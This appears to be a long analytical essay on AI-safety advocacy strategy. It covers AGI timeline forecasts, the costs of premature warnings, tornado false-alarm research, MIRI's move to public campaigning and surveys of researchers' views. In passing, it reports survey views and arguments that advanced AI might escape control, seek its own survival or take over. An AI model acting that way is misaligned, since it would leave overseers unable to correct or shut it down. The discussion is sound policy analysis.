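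Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that people should pay more attention to early arrival dates for AI. Many people will have the chance to work on a danger that is fifty years away, but only those alive and interested now can work on one that comes soon. Extra work also tends to help less when a lot has already been done. An hour of work therefore helps more if AI comes early, because fewer hours will be spent in total.

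He made this precise by comparing AI that came within 20 years with AI that came 20 to 70 years away. Since nobody knew how hard the safety problem was, he assumed that the chance of solving it rose with the logarithm of the total effort, so one more unit of work was worth less in proportion to the total. The value of work on early AI, compared with work on later AI, was then the product of three ratios:

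- how likely early AI was compared with later AI;
- how well-aimed today's work would be for early AI compared with later AI;
- how much work the later problem would get in total compared with the early one.

Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates, and the medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product implies that work on early AI is about 3.3 times as valuable as work on later AI, even though the researchers thought early AI was much less likely.

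In another version he supposed that work attracts more work, so that a 1% increase today leaves the total 1% higher forever. The answer then depended on how likely each problem was and how much work each had received so far. The median estimate for the ratio of past work was 3, so the result was 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which made work on later AI about one and a half times as valuable as work on early AI. He thought the truth was between the two versions and leaned slightly toward doing more about early AI. But the researchers disagreed so much that using one person's estimates instead of another's could reverse the answer.

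Public campaigns look more like the second version, since their supporters are meant to recruit more supporters. The best argument for preparing for short timelines is therefore strongest for direct technical work and weaker for both gradual outreach and explicit warnings.

Oscar Delaney's *What timelines to act on* (2026) lists considerations for choosing which AGI arrival dates to prepare for. Several favour early dates. Few other people are preparing for them, and it is easier to predict what will help while the world still looks much as it does today. Someone who thinks AI will probably turn out fine may also believe that most of the disasters happen when it arrives unusually fast, and should then prepare for those cases. It is also easier to change plans if an early date passes without AGI than to catch up if AGI arrives sooner than expected.

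Changing course later is harder after issuing warnings than after most other projects. A researcher can drop a quick project and start a slower one next year without anyone minding, but a campaigner can't take back a public warning that time is almost out. How much harm that does depends on how people treat warnings that turn out to be premature. Closing an outreach program is also hard to undo because, as Delaney observes, nobody can build a community in a rush at the end.

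On the other side, he listed work that has to happen in stages, possibly including some international agreements. He added that advocates who think the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen may do better to plan for a later one. Both points count against relying on a treaty if AGI is close, which is when campaigners most want one.

Delaney's other argument for planning around late dates applies to MIRI in particular. Someone who thinks doom is very likely should expect that people survive mainly in futures where AI comes late and there is time to prepare, so those are probably the futures where effort could change the outcome. A pessimist can thus have a reason to plan for long timelines while expecting short ones. MIRI would presumably answer that the world has to lengthen the timeline by halting AI, and that someone has to ask for the halt now.

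Delaney thought the reasons for acting on early dates were somewhat stronger overall, and suggested planning for the date by which there is a 30% chance of AGI. Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 gave a 27% chance by 2028, which would put that date around the end of 2028. A two-year campaign might finish just in time, but a six-year one would finish too late.

### What work is worth if AGI comes soon

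In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill question the idea that effort counts for more if AGI is close. They compare three cases, in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They ask how much good a person could do in each case, which they call leverage, and set aside how likely each case is.

Advocates of focusing on early dates usually count only how much they could reduce the risk of AI taking over. Taylor and MacAskill multiplied that reduction by how good the future would be if AI didn't take over. Avoiding a takeover is worth less if a handful of people then seize power, or if a war or an engineered pandemic follows. They each guessed the chance of getting past these and other failures if AI didn't take over. Taylor's figures were 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045. MacAskill's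 were much lower, at 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043, but were also highest for 2035.

Taylor and MacAskill both thought that a fast transition in 2027 would make it easier for a small group to take control. For a transition in 2045, their main concern was that China would be more likely to lead, which they expected to concentrate power more. Taylor's figures make avoiding a takeover in 2035 worth 29% more than avoiding one in 2027, and MacAskill's make it worth 54% more. Someone who could cut the 2035 risk by one percentage point should therefore work on 2027 instead only if they could cut the 2027 risk by at least about 1.3 to 1.5 points.

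They thought well-informed researchers and policymakers who could start at once probably met this condition, because there would be so few of them if AI came soon. They thought funders probably didn't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years, when there is no time to train people or build organizations. They therefore advised funders to think more about dates nearer 2035. They tentatively recommended dates as late as 2045 for people trying to improve the future in ways other than preventing a takeover.

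The estimates are very rough. Forethought published them as a research note, and Taylor and MacAskill said that on a different day they might have estimated that the future is most valuable if AI comes early. Their conceptual point is more solid. A campaign needs money, staff and time to grow, so it looks more like a funder's project than a researcher's. Short timelines don't automatically make it a good use of a funder's or a researcher's resources.

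Their figures could also support asking for a halt. If delaying automated AI research from 2027 to 2035 made the future 29 to 54% more valuable and also reduced the chance of a takeover, a campaign that won those eight years would be very valuable, with a W far above 1. However, they did not quite estimate the effect of a halt. In their 2035 scenario, AI arrives later because progress turned out to be hard, which would also slow the final steps. If governments hold AI back by law while computers and methods keep improving, the final steps might be very fast once the law ends.

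### Using the 10% year as the deadline

Greg Colbourn, who had called for a moratorium in 2023, went further than Delaney in January 2026. He proposed setting the deadline for a global treaty against superintelligence at the year by which AGI had a 10% chance of arriving, rather than at the median year. He took the forecasts to imply a deadline of 2026.

Colbourn adapted a thought experiment by Stuart Russell, in which aliens email humanity to say they will arrive in fifty years. In Colbourn's version, astronomers see something that might be a spacecraft and put the chance that it will land this year at 10%. He thought people would do much more about it than they were doing about AI.

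One commenter disputed the 10% figure, objecting that the forecasts behind it used lists of abilities, like the Metaculus definition of "weak AGI" that PauseAI had cited, and that a company could train a system to do everything on those lists that wasn't dangerous. Colbourn replied that a single system that met every condition would have to be quite general, and that AGI could then automate the development of something far more capable. After some discussion, he accepted that a system could be trained for just those tasks, but noted that nobody seemed to be doing it.

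The proposal has some merit, because people buy insurance before a fire is more likely than not, and a treaty that arrives after the danger is useless. But the 10% year comes very early on almost any forecast. In the model, it is three years away if the median is 20 years, about sixteen months away if the median is nine years, and seven months away if the median is four years. Under the proposal, even someone with a fairly long timeline would need to have a treaty within three years.

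A deadline like this is a reason to start now, but it is a poor way to choose between plans because it rules out nearly all of them. With a median of nine years, a treaty that took five years would miss Colbourn's sixteen-month deadline by more than three and a half years, but would still have a 68% chance of being in time. Someone who dropped every plan that would miss the deadline would give up that chance. They might also drop the two-year warning campaign, which had an 86% chance.

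Ord shares Colbourn's interest in a ban but expects transformative AI later. In the July 2026 interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he told Rob Wiblin that a ban on superintelligence and a treaty between the United States and China were both possible, and that transformative AI was likely a decade away. It is more reasonable to hope for a treaty with ten years left than with one. People who put the most effort into asking for a halt because they expect AGI soonest should therefore be the least confident of getting one in time.

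### Different organizations for different dates

In the model, one organization chooses between two plans. But across a whole movement, some groups can prepare for short timelines and others for long ones, without settling which forecast is right.

Cotton-Barratt suggested separate efforts for early and late AI, because one strategy that tries to handle both may do neither well. Delaney wanted people to specialize by position, with staff at AI companies and in key government jobs concentrating on very short timelines, because they can act on them, and high-school students concentrating on longer ones, because they can't do much yet. This advice holds even if both groups believe the same forecast, so a student who chooses to do a PhD doesn't necessarily expect AGI in 2045.

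Campaigners can make the same argument. Duleba defended MIRI's bluntness partly by arguing that many other organizations were already being diplomatic. Suppose outreach is so crowded that one more organization would add only 0.6 instead of 1. With a median of 20 years and a two-year campaign, the break-even W falls from 1.10 to 0.75. Cutting the median to nine years instead would lower the break-even W only to 0.90, so in this example crowding strengthens the case for warnings more than the shorter timeline does. An organization could therefore have moved to public campaigning because of crowding alone, without changing its timeline.

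This kind of specialization works only if the groups don't interfere with each other. Engineers at two companies can pursue separate safety projects without harming each other's work. But outreach workers and campaigners often share a reputation, because a professor who hears on the news that AI will kill everyone may not know that the person asking for a meeting belongs to a different organization. The organization running the campaign would then bear only part of C, and people who chose the slow method would bear the rest.

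## What if the warnings prove too early?

The value of C, the harm from a false alarm in that model, was invented, and nobody has measured that harm for AI. But several people have described how warnings about AI could backfire, and social scientists have studied whether false tornado warnings make people ignore the next one.

### The fear of a quiet decade

In 2023, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum worried that the effort to alert the public had succeeded too soon. The writer thought AI capable of causing extinction was probably more than 10 years away, and perhaps more than 20 or 30. But colleagues outside the field had gathered from the news that it was close, and Hinton had spoken of 5 to 20 years.

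The writer imagined leading scientists, chief executives and politicians staking their reputations on a danger that failed to appear. AI would bring its promised benefits, along with the everyday harms that AI ethics researchers had warned about. By 2028 the alarm of 2023 would look silly. When AI later became truly dangerous, political leaders would be harder to persuade because they remembered how foolish people had looked the last time.

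The writer still thought early warnings might be necessary. They advised saying openly that this kind of AI was quite likely more than a decade away, cooperating with the ethics researchers, and planning for the embarrassment of politicians who had spoken up.

Prominent people did stake their reputations, as the signatures on the extinction statement show.

Commenters disagreed about what a decade without catastrophe would do to those reputations. One expected AI to be so impressive by 2033 that few people would accuse the campaigners of 2023 of crying wolf, even if dangerous AI was still 20 years off. The writer called this a strong counterargument. Another thought impressive AI would make things worse, because people would enjoy it, see little harm, and complain that "doomers" had slowed down something wonderful. Both commenters expected AI to keep impressing people, and it has, so that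 alone doesn't show which of them was right.

Some people began to dismiss the warnings. At a New York Times event in late 2024, the columnist Kevin Roose said people were discounting predictions of catastrophe because companies kept releasing new systems and no catastrophe followed. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, feared a "boy-who-cried wolf situation when true AGI does arrive" and complained that melodrama about AGI distracted people from cybercrime and misinformation. MIT Technology Review published interviews with Hinton, Bengio and other worried researchers in a package of stories on "Hype Correction", according to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*.

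There is less evidence of people ignoring later warnings. In *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, published in The Atlantic, Wong (2025) described the people giving warnings as more panicked but also harder to dismiss. The forum writer guessed in 2023 that most AI researchers didn't see a serious, imminent danger. The 2026 survey that Sandle reported asked a different question, but the support it found for a slowdown suggests that researchers haven't turned against the warnings.

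The writer's main fear can't be tested yet. It is not yet 2028, and AI has advanced quickly enough that people are still discussing the subject. According to the Forecasting Research Institute panel's forecasts, however, AGI probably still won't exist in 2033.

### Which claims would a quiet decade refute?

Another forum contributor, looking for the failed predictions Roose seemed to have in mind, asked on Twitter for any specific forecast of an AI catastrophe that had already proved wrong. Nobody produced one that qualified, although fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of them were probably sympathetic. The pause letter, the extinction statement and Yudkowsky's TIME article gave no dates.

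The search did find some demands for strict rules that looked excessive in hindsight. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit, placed models trained with as few as 10^23 operations in a category that could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. Meta had already released a model above that level. Critics often treat asking for a rule as predicting a disaster without it, though the two are different. The contributor also conceded that if AI able to disempower humanity didn't arrive within ten years, it would be fair to say that the AI safety community had cried wolf.

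Whether that would be fair depends on what people actually claimed. The table assumes that AGI still doesn't exist at the end of 2033 and that AI has caused no catastrophe.

| Claim | After a quiet decade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: "country of geniuses in a data center" by early 2027 | Wrong |
| Colbourn, 2023: people might have only months | Less credible, but he said only "might" |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026: 50% chance of expert-level AI by 2030, 90% some time after 2050 | Less credible, but not refuted |
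| Hinton, 2023: 5 to 20 years | Open until 2043 |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025: if anyone builds it, everyone dies | Not refuted, because nobody has built it |

A forecast stated as a probability can lose some of its credibility without losing all of it. Suppose listeners trust two forecasters equally, and one gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving within the decade while the other gives it 10%. If the decade passes without AGI, listeners should then put 90% of their trust in the second forecaster, whose forecast made that outcome nine times as likely. If the first had said 50%, the split would be only 64% to 36%. MIRI's researchers, with their nine-year median, would lose about as much trust as the forecaster who said 50%.

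Decades in which nothing happens can't disprove a conditional warning that has no date. That protects the speaker, but it also gives listeners little chance to judge how well the speaker predicts things. The contributor who searched for failed forecasts thought people had every right to be suspicious of a predicted disaster that can be put off forever. Yudkowsky has generally refused to give dates, though one critic pointed to his bet with the economist Bryan Caplan about whether the world will end by 2030.

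A warning that leaves out timelines can fail to give people a sense of urgency. In a discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, one participant defended the narrow claim in its title, arguing that saying AI is close would do harm if it turned out to be far away. *AI 2027* could make the forecasts, and MIRI could explain what was at stake. Someone else would rather have had 20 people who believed in both the danger and the urgency than 100 who believed only in the danger.

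Listeners may forget these distinctions. A newspaper reader who saw Colbourn's warning would probably remember the months and forget the "might". A successful warning can also look like a false alarm. Programmers spent more than a decade fixing the "year 2000" bug, which could have made computers misread dates, and when little went wrong, many people decided the fuss had been foolish. If campaigners won a halt to AI development and AGI had not arrived by 2033 as a result, they could face the same complaint.

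### Policies that make sense only if AGI is close

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has worried about the same problem. In March 2025, he wrote in *Import AI 405* that he had so far recommended only "no regret" policies, which help whether powerful AI arrives in 2030 or 2040 (Clark, 2025). They included outside testing of AI systems, better monitoring of the economy, and more investment in the security of AI companies.

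He had begun to fear that powerful AI might arrive by late 2026 or 2027, in which case these policies would almost certainly not be enough. The stronger ones would be costly mistakes if it came late:

- Extreme security could make life at AI companies so unpleasant that they later abandoned it.
- Compulsory testing by outsiders before release would slow development and could cause a backlash, as a 2024 bill in California had.
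- Loud warnings about particular misuses of AI, or demonstrations of them, could win politicians' attention. If the misuses didn't happen, the warners would look like Chicken Little and people would take less notice of later risks. The warnings might also give someone ideas.

Clark was at least as worried about doing too little as about raising a false alarm, though critics of the campaigners can quote his Chicken Little passage. Some forum readers thought he was talking himself into the stronger policies. His example was about misuse, and warnings about misuse are easier to check than warnings about extinction. If someone warns that criminals will soon use AI for a certain kind of attack, people will know within a few years whether the criminals did.

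The leader of PauseAI US has argued that a strong proposal shouldn't depend on every small change in a forecast, and that a pause is unusually robust to such changes. This argument holds for someone who thinks superintelligence would be deadly whenever it arrived. Someone less sure would have to weigh the benefits lost during a long pause, which would be greater if the danger were decades away.

### Could progress in alignment discredit MIRI?

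A warning can also be wrong about how hard a problem is. In a comment on MIRI's January 2024 announcement, Wei Dai, who had been arguing with MIRI about its strategy since at least 2011, asked what would happen if it put all its effort into saying that alignment is hard and researchers then appeared to make progress. Whether the progress was real or most people just couldn't tell that it wasn't, he thought MIRI and its allies could lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to their other reasons for concern. A commenter on the 2023 forum post had described how this could happen, with training on human feedback keeping chatbots well behaved and everything seeming fine to anyone who wasn't thinking deeply about the risk.

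A commenter called orthonormal replied that MIRI was right "to call it as they see it", and that if MIRI proved wrong about alignment, people *should* trust it less on other subjects and put more trust in the organizations that had been right.

Someone speaking for MIRI had drafted nearly the same answer. That reply added that MIRI used other arguments too, and that its staff didn't all think alignment was equally hard. It also said it was relatively easy to show policymakers that nobody had solved alignment, that experts disagreed about how to solve it, and that most leaders in the field saw a serious chance of failing to solve it in time. Showing them that a solution was generations away would be much harder.

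Orthonormal's principle is fair to MIRI but doesn't protect anyone else. Dai pointed out in the same MIRI discussion that a mistake on this scale could taint everyone who called for a pause. He himself put the chance of doom from failed alignment at about 50% and thought his estimates more than justified a pause. The second reply is a better defense, because "nobody has solved it" stays true even after a lot of partial progress. But it works only if listeners remember that modest claim and not the stronger one.

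This kind of false alarm can happen even if timelines are short. MIRI could be right about when AGI will arrive and still lose its audience because earlier AI systems behaved well.

### What tornado warnings show

In the United States, about three-quarters of tornado warnings are false alarms. The share varies from place to place, which lets researchers check whether people who get more false alarms respond less to real danger.

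*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, by Simmons and Sutter, compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a higher share of warnings had been false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29% and expected injuries by 14 to 32%. Simmons and Sutter had data on casualties but not on whether the victims had ignored a warning.

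Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed 804 residents of counties that had received tornado warnings, asking within a month of each event what they had done. They estimated that when the share of false alarms was ten percentage points higher, the odds that someone took any protective action were about 18% lower.

Oddly, these people had little idea how common false alarms were. About 65% rated their frequency 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most areas more than half of the warnings were false. Past false alarms may have affected people without their keeping count, or the counties may have differed in some other way. Trainor and colleagues urged significant caution about their result and noted that most earlier research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes had found no such effect.

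Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, didn't find one either. They used four online surveys with 4,162 participants in the southeastern United States. A county's actual share of false alarms didn't predict whether people said they had taken action after a warning. This was not just a lack of data, since their estimates were precise enough to make an effect as large as Trainor's unlikely in that region. People who *thought* false alarms were common were slightly more likely to act. After a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, but 44% said they would be more critical of it. (What people say they would do is weaker evidence than what they did.)

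An earlier analysis by Simmons and Sutter may be more relevant to AI because it covers warnings that come too early. Warnings reduced deaths most when they came 10 to 15 minutes before the tornado. With longer notice, more people died than with no warning at all, possibly because people assumed the warning was a false alarm when no tornado appeared right away.

The comparison with AI is limited. People in these areas know that tornadoes exist, so a false alarm may lead them to doubt the forecaster but not the danger. Nobody has seen AI cause an extinction, so a failed warning could make people doubt the danger itself. Tornado warnings also expire quickly, and about one in four comes true, which gives forecasters a chance to win back trust. People who warn of extinction can't win it back by pointing to an earlier extinction. Responding to a tornado warning also takes a family only half an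 hour in the basement, while a halt to AI would disrupt companies and their customers far more, and they would be angrier if it proved unnecessary.

The tornado studies therefore can't provide a value for C. But they make it less plausible that one premature warning would discredit all later ones, because many people still take shelter when three warnings in four are false. A forecaster who gives a danger a 25% chance should expect it not to happen three times out of four.

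### Waiting for a fire alarm

Yudkowsky answered a version of the objection in 2017, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He described a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thought the students with the actors were afraid of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm works because it makes leaving socially acceptable, even though the alarm is usually false. He couldn't remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a real fire.

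Yudkowsky argued that no alarm would announce AGI, because people would always be able to dispute the signs. Even inventors misjudge how close they are. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he and his brother achieved it. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quoted Yudkowsky's conclusion that people who wait will in the best case act too late to help much, and in the average case won't act until it is essentially over.

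One of Yudkowsky's expectations now looks doubtful. He thought it might not become acceptable to say that AGI was ten years away until very shortly before the end, and that heads of major AI groups would still be ridiculing the fear of extinction then. In 2023, three of them instead signed a statement about that risk. In 2025, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wrote that predicting human-level AI before 2050 "used to be a bold claim". Either AGI is very close, or people respond to early signs of danger better than Yudkowsky expected.

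He was mainly urging people to start alignment research early, and a researcher who starts too early loses some time but little credibility. He also thought people could rarely predict an invention confidently more than a year or two ahead, though they could sometimes say what would follow from it, whenever it came. This supports warning that superintelligence would be deadly, but undermines any warning that it will arrive by a certain year.

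### The cost of saying nothing

Experts can also lose credibility by staying quiet. Ripberger and colleagues found that when the National Weather Service failed to predict tornadoes, people trusted it less, as they did after false alarms, and were less inclined to respond to future warnings. AI forecasters face a similar risk. One participant in a debate about timelines noted that Ajeya Cotra had taken blame for a forecast that put AI too far away, and thought she would deserve credit if the louder predictions of 2027 failed.

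If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to blame the experts who had kept quiet. They would face blame only after a smaller disaster, if survivors learned that researchers had privately expected something worse. Experts who thought only of their reputations would therefore say too little about extinction.

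## What did the change cost in researchers' trust and in research?

The campaigners' change of course could have been a mistake even if AGI arrives as soon as they feared. In 2023 and 2024, critics worried that writing op-eds took time away from alignment research, and that researchers who heard calls for governments to shut down their field might stop listening to the people making them. Some also feared that a public fight would divide people who had been cooperating.

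### The research MIRI gave up

MIRI printed a dissent by Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, in a footnote to its January 2024 announcement. She agreed that MIRI could help push for regulation in the short term, but thought it was better suited to research after that. She wanted it to hire more people for experimental work and focus on technical questions regulators would need answered, such as how to write safety standards based on measurements.

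Thiergart also disagreed with MIRI's plan to reach the public with mostly philosophical arguments. She thought there was a greater shortage of technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, that would persuade regulators, scientific advisers to governments, and decision-makers at AI companies. She expected more from influencing those companies and building a scientific consensus than from hoping for major regulation within one to three years.

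She was planning for the next few years, so her objection is hard to dismiss as a defense of the slow method, and someone with a very short timeline could agree with all of it. MIRI did some of what she asked. By May 2024, it listed "technical governance research" among its priorities, alongside policy and communications and ahead of technical alignment research.

The commenter who thought researchers might solve alignment within ten years feared instead that the whole field was moving toward policy or existing research agendas when it needed people with new concepts. Lorentz and Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity before Einstein but never took the last step, because they were committed to the usual notions of space and time. If everyone in a field shares a mistaken assumption, progress can look impossible when it is only hard. The commenter suspected that MIRI's assumptions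 were mistaken in this way and wanted more people to start from different ones.

This kind of progress is also hard to see coming. Outsiders see only someone "doing some weird thing over there" until the theory is finished and suddenly makes sense to them. The lack of visible progress by 2024 was therefore weak evidence about progress by 2030.

Yudkowsky thought safety research could take 30 years, while the median estimate for AGI among MIRI's researchers was nine years away. If the research takes a fixed 30 years of work, like building a bridge, it can't finish in nine. If it depends on a breakthrough that is equally likely to come in any year, with even odds of coming within 30, the chance of getting it within nine years is roughly 19%. That is too low to rely on, but higher than the chance many people at MIRI would have given a worldwide halt.

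MIRI had already argued that technical work was unlikely to succeed in time unless policy gave the field longer. Soares and Yudkowsky went further. They thought people shouldn't attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence and should first find ways to make humans smarter, so they saw little loss in giving up alignment research. One commenter objected that raising human intelligence by selecting embryos would take decades to generations. Another replied that scientists already knew of enough genetic variants to raise an embryo's IQ by about 30 points through editing, though an adult's probably by much less. Children born from edited embryos would have to grow up before they could do research, so that route would still need a long halt to AI development.

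MIRI had less research to give up in 2023 than the announcement might suggest, because it had already judged its main program a failure in 2020 and had made no effort to expand its older theoretical team in 2021 and 2022. Safety research elsewhere grew quickly, but most of the new conference papers were on established topics such as interpretability. They don't show whether more people were trying original approaches to the underlying problem, as the commenter wanted.

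Another reader thought MIRI had done harm by giving up so publicly, because this demoralized young people who might have solved the problem. Someone replied that people should pursue the plans they believe in, and shouldn't keep up a hopeless one just to get others to attempt it. This person had also found MIRI's decision demoralizing but was going to keep working. Any such effect on newcomers was too small to empty the training programs, and MATS still had about 18 applicants for every place in the summer of 2026.

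### An informal argument for a very large request

The strongest complaint about trust came from a reader commenting on MIRI's May 2024 communications strategy. The reader first praised its honesty, then put the chance of human extinction from AI this century below 20% and believed several people at MIRI put it above 80% if there were no global pause.

The reader wrote that MIRI's case relied on analogies, metaphors and vague supporting claims, which made it difficult to answer precisely. It also rarely included predictions about what should happen before the disaster. The reader argued that a theory strong enough to predict extinction with high confidence should predict something about the years leading up to it, so that others could check whether it was right. Shutting down a whole field on the basis of such arguments seemed "premature".

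One commenter replied that scientists can predict the climate of 2100 without knowing the weather in two months. A third commenter pointed out that the same scientists also predict the climate of 2040 and 2070, and that their forecast for 2100 would be suspicious if they didn't. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will be next month. Someone else brought up Leonardo da Vinci, who guessed that people would fly because birds do. He was right, although people didn't end up flying with the birdlike wings of early designs.

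The da Vinci example helps MIRI only a little. It shows that someone can know a thing is possible without knowing the steps, which supports the claim that people could build superintelligence but not the disputed claim that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone.

Another critic reviewed MIRI's past expectations. Yudkowsky had thought a small group might write a program that improved itself into an AGI, and he had dismissed neural networks and played down the importance of computing power. Language models also did what people meant surprisingly readily. A defender replied that many bad outcomes didn't depend on MIRI's particular story, and that optimists had no convincing account of how life with such machines would go well.

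These weaknesses were older than the public campaign, but the campaign asked people to do more on the strength of MIRI's argument. A machine learning researcher might accept a small nonprofit studying a speculative danger, yet want much better evidence before governments close her lab. The doubts also outlasted the first wave of warnings. In December 2025, Kraus reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and still considered the argument unsettled.

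MIRI had expected a loss of this kind. Duleba accepted that people might discount MIRI's views or stop inviting it for a while, and hoped that it would keep a reputation for plain speaking. But she also noted that some policymakers couldn't judge MIRI's claims themselves, so MIRI had to reach their advisers. If those advisers consult machine learning researchers, MIRI still needs some researchers to take its argument seriously.

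### Do researchers doubt the danger because they haven't heard the arguments?

If researchers doubt the danger mainly because nobody has explained it to them, blunt warnings may have done little harm, and better explanations would help. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) tested this idea on 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from the same Cambridge fellowship as Field.

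Field took common objections from 42 of Vael Gates's interviews and turned them into nine statements. The table gives some of the answers. The last three columns are averages on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Share of all who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
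| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The answers formed two clusters. The first group saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that someone could always switch them off, and that the risks were overstated. The second group saw advanced AI as an agent that might escape control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself. The first group generally wanted AGI sooner.

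Most respondents had little contact with safety research. For example, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 21% said they knew it fairly well or well. Instrumental convergence is the idea that an AI with almost any goal would also pursue things that help it reach that goal, such as its own survival. People who knew less about such ideas were also less worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we could always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest.

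Field suggested that skepticism might come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement, but his data give that only modest support. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Part of that correlation could have come from the sample's ten or so safety researchers, who knew the terms and were worried. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about the subject.

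Evidence from a much larger survey suggests the opposite. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little" gave a median chance of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. The median for all respondents was the same, so researchers who had barely considered the question were evidently not dismissing the risk.

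Field also tested whether the style of a warning matters. He randomly gave each person one of four short readings: a sober summary of the problem by Stuart Russell, a dramatic near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, an older essay about dangerous technologies, or, for comparison, a *Wired* article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Readers found Russell's summary the most convincing. One reader complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another objected to extending a line on a graph into the future. But none of the readings changed people's beliefs by a statistically significant amount.

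Blunt warnings therefore didn't measurably alienate these readers or win them over. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The reading also took under five minutes, so the study can't show how researchers respond to hearing for years that their work might kill everyone. In Hobbhahn's experience, academics took him less seriously when he led with extinction, so the effect of repeated warnings is still a worry.

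The two clusters suggest that much of the disagreement is about what AI will become, which defining terms or softening the tone would not resolve. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, found a similar divide. About 5% of researchers who thought AGI was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Researchers who didn't think AGI was inevitable were five times as likely as those who did to name hype.

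### Flailing, and the fear that a pause would backfire

In May 2023, a reader downvoted Greg Colbourn's call for a moratorium for fear of people "flailing" by using bad arguments, making the subject partisan, or otherwise doing harm while trying to help. The reader did tentatively approve of activism and of asking governments to step in.

The reader also mentioned the unilateralist's curse, a problem that arises when any member of a group can act alone. Suppose ten campaigners each consider a stunt that would damage the whole cause, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it a good idea. If they judge independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one goes ahead. The stunt would then harm everyone who warns about AI, including those who held back.

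Colbourn answered that things were already very bad, and that no group of activists could do as much harm as the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic had done. That may be true, but smaller mistakes are still worth avoiding. Another reader gave him an example. Colbourn had cited two papers to show that academics were recklessly making AI more efficient, but one of them used GPT-4 to design small image-recognition networks, on data so limited that the reader thought the work had no bearing on systems like GPT-4. If technical readers find that one claim in a warning is wrong, they may not check its stronger claims.

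Nora Belrose, a machine learning researcher, thought even a well-run campaign could do harm if it succeeded. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (September 2023), she argued that engineers make complex things safe by trying them, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. A pause would confine alignment researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought they could already align fairly well. She pointed to the years before 2020, when researchers had no general AI to experiment on and mostly produced theories. MIRI itself admitted that its work from that period had failed.

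Belrose and the commenter who wanted new concepts were both more hopeful about alignment than MIRI, but they favored opposite kinds of research. Belrose blamed the failure on theory without experiments, while the commenter thought hardly anyone had tried original theory yet.

Her second argument was that hardware would keep improving during a pause that didn't cover chips. The computing power that a dollar buys had been doubling every two and a half years, so it would grow sixteenfold during a ten-year pause. When the pause ended, companies could use all that power at once, and AI might improve too suddenly for anyone to correct its mistakes. She also expected work to move to countries and secret labs that cared less about safety, and thought that when to end the pause would become a culture-war issue almost unconnected to the state of the research.

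One reader of Belrose's essay *AI pause will likely backfire* rejected her claim that supporters of a pause had the burden of proof. The reader wrote that most technologies carry essentially no risk of catastrophe, so the usual presumption in favor of new technology doesn't apply to one that does. For this reader, the main question was whether other countries would join. Others defended a national pause as a stopgap until there was an international agreement. Belrose replied that they couldn't assume a national pause would lead to one. She opposed a global pause too, because she thought the institutions needed to enforce it could lead to permanent tyranny.

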